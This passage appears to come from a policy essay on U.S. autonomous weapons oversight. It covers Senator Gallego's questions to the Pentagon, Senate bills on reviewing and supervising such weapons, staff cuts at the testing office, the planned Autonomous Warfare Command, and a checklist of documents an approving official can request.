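A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26:

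1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to get American forces expelled from allied countries?
3. How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate these weapons into causing such accidents?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in their territory?
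6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons?

Ordinary accident statistics don't capture the risk in the third question, because an enemy who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. But none of the six questions requires a maximum error rate, so the department could answer them all without committing itself to anything a tester could check.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the senior review delays programs or how many faults it finds.

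### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put the review into law and start it earlier, before prototyping. It would also give most of the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding.

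The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two levels, those that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and those that pose a moderate to high risk. But the review process is the same for both levels, so a weapon's rating would not affect how closely officials examine it. An approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. A drone with monthly software updates could change 36 times in that period. The bill would require testing of those changes, but not necessarily a new review.

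One exception in the Coons-Reed bill would allow a weapon that no human continuously monitors. The defense secretary would first have to determine that it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then give the congressional defense committees 30 days to object. Comparing it with a supervised weapon is more useful than requiring an undefined "acceptable" level, because testers can run both weapons through the same scenarios. The value of the comparison would depend on choosing a good supervised weapon and including scenarios with jamming and civilians.

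Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the annual defense policy act. Under the committee's text, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which would provide the accident count missing today if programs report honestly. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

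Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, proposed a more specific rule in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). An armed unmanned system with a lost or poor link could not select and attack a target unless an authorized operator had already selected it. A tester could cut the link, show the drone a new target and check that it doesn't fire. Few of the other proposals are so easy to test. The rule would also forbid drones that can find and attack new targets under jamming, which some commanders want.

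### Fewer testers and new buyers

All of these reviews depend on test results, and the office that oversees operational testing has lost many of its staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and gave it seven days to end contractor support. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

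The GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, found that the cuts included staff who assess individual weapon programs. It warned that continued shortages would make it hard for the office to oversee testing effectively. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate committee would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. Without more staff, the office would probably have to rely more on data from the programs it is supposed to check.

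The department's AI office has lost some of its independence as well. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), one of the AI office's leaders argued that the move lets it work faster. But the same under secretary now promotes new technology, supervises the AI office and helps decide which autonomous weapons enter development. The Coons-Reed bill would give the under secretary even more of that decision.

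The Pentagon is reorganizing how it buys and uses these weapons. Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems and defenses against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each military service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

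The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1. The memo, dated November 30, describes the necessary legislation as pending. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers instead.

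The 2023 directive makes the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing autonomous weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for approval. Other combatant commands are responsible mainly for using weapons as approved. If the new command starts buying its own weapons, somebody will have to make it responsible for testing, legal reviews and submissions too. The overdue revision of the directive would be an obvious place to do so.

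### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warned that competitors were deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Hegseth concludes from the war in Ukraine that the winning side needs a system built to adapt quickly. If an enemy changes its jammers every few weeks, a drone that takes a year to approve may be useless when it arrives.

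Jamming is also the best argument for autonomy. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can find and attack targets without a radio link. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that could continue after losing their signal, although operators had chosen the final target groups. The Ukrainian attack shows that humans can select targets for drones that resist jamming when the targets are parked aircraft, but this is harder when the targets move.

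Hegseth has applied the argument about delay most directly to defenses against drones. In a memo of November 5, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such defenses as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This is a good idea in principle, because a death that a delayed weapon would have prevented, unlike an accident, usually doesn't lead to an investigation report. But officials should also record the faults that reviews find, because if they record only the risks of delay, they will learn to approve everything.

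However, the senior review is probably not the main obstacle for these defenses, because a supervised system that shoots down drones over a base is already exempt. Hegseth's complaint is therefore better evidence against other approvals than against Directive 3000.09.

Gallego argues that a hasty revision could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to American forces. In that case, a weapon fielded early to help American troops could leave them worse off. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report on AI projects, some involving target recognition, that don't always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. Hall's argument that existing reviews make autonomous weapons safe enough depends on programs following the rules and on reviewers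 having the staff to check that they do.

Part of the dispute comes down to a comparison that officials could try to make for each weapon. Suppose a new defense would save two lives a month, a review takes six months, and the review has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people. Waiting costs 12 lives and saves three on average, so the weapon should go out now. If the review takes only one month, waiting costs two lives and still saves three, so the review is worth doing. (The figures are illustrative, and real estimates would be very uncertain.)

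This suggests that the speed of the review matters as much as its strictness. Agreed pass marks and more testers would speed up reviews without weakening them. When the test office is cut, the remaining staff must either take longer or check less.

### Questions to ask before accepting the risk

An official asked to approve the system can't repeat the tests or read all the software, but can ask for specific documents. Before deciding, the official should record as open any question below that the documents don't answer.

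| Question | Document that should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the weapon need the senior review, and has it passed? | The approval under Directive 3000.09, or the written finding that the weapon is exempt |
| Which hazards remain, what is their combined risk, and who has accepted them? | The hazard tracking record, with signed acceptances |
| Did the safety board examine this munition on this vehicle? | The board's written findings |
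| What must the system never do, and did testers try to make it happen? | The requirements specification and the test report |
| Did the tests use the current software in the conditions of the planned mission? | The operational test report, with software versions |
| Can an ordinary operator notice a wrong action and stop it in time? | Results of timed trials with a normal workload |
| What happens when the link fails? | The lost-link requirement and its test results |
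| Which changes would end this approval? | The post-deployment test plan |
| What would waiting cost? | The commander's statement of urgent need, with its assumptions |
| Which objections has nobody answered? | The safety case, including the objections of an independent team |
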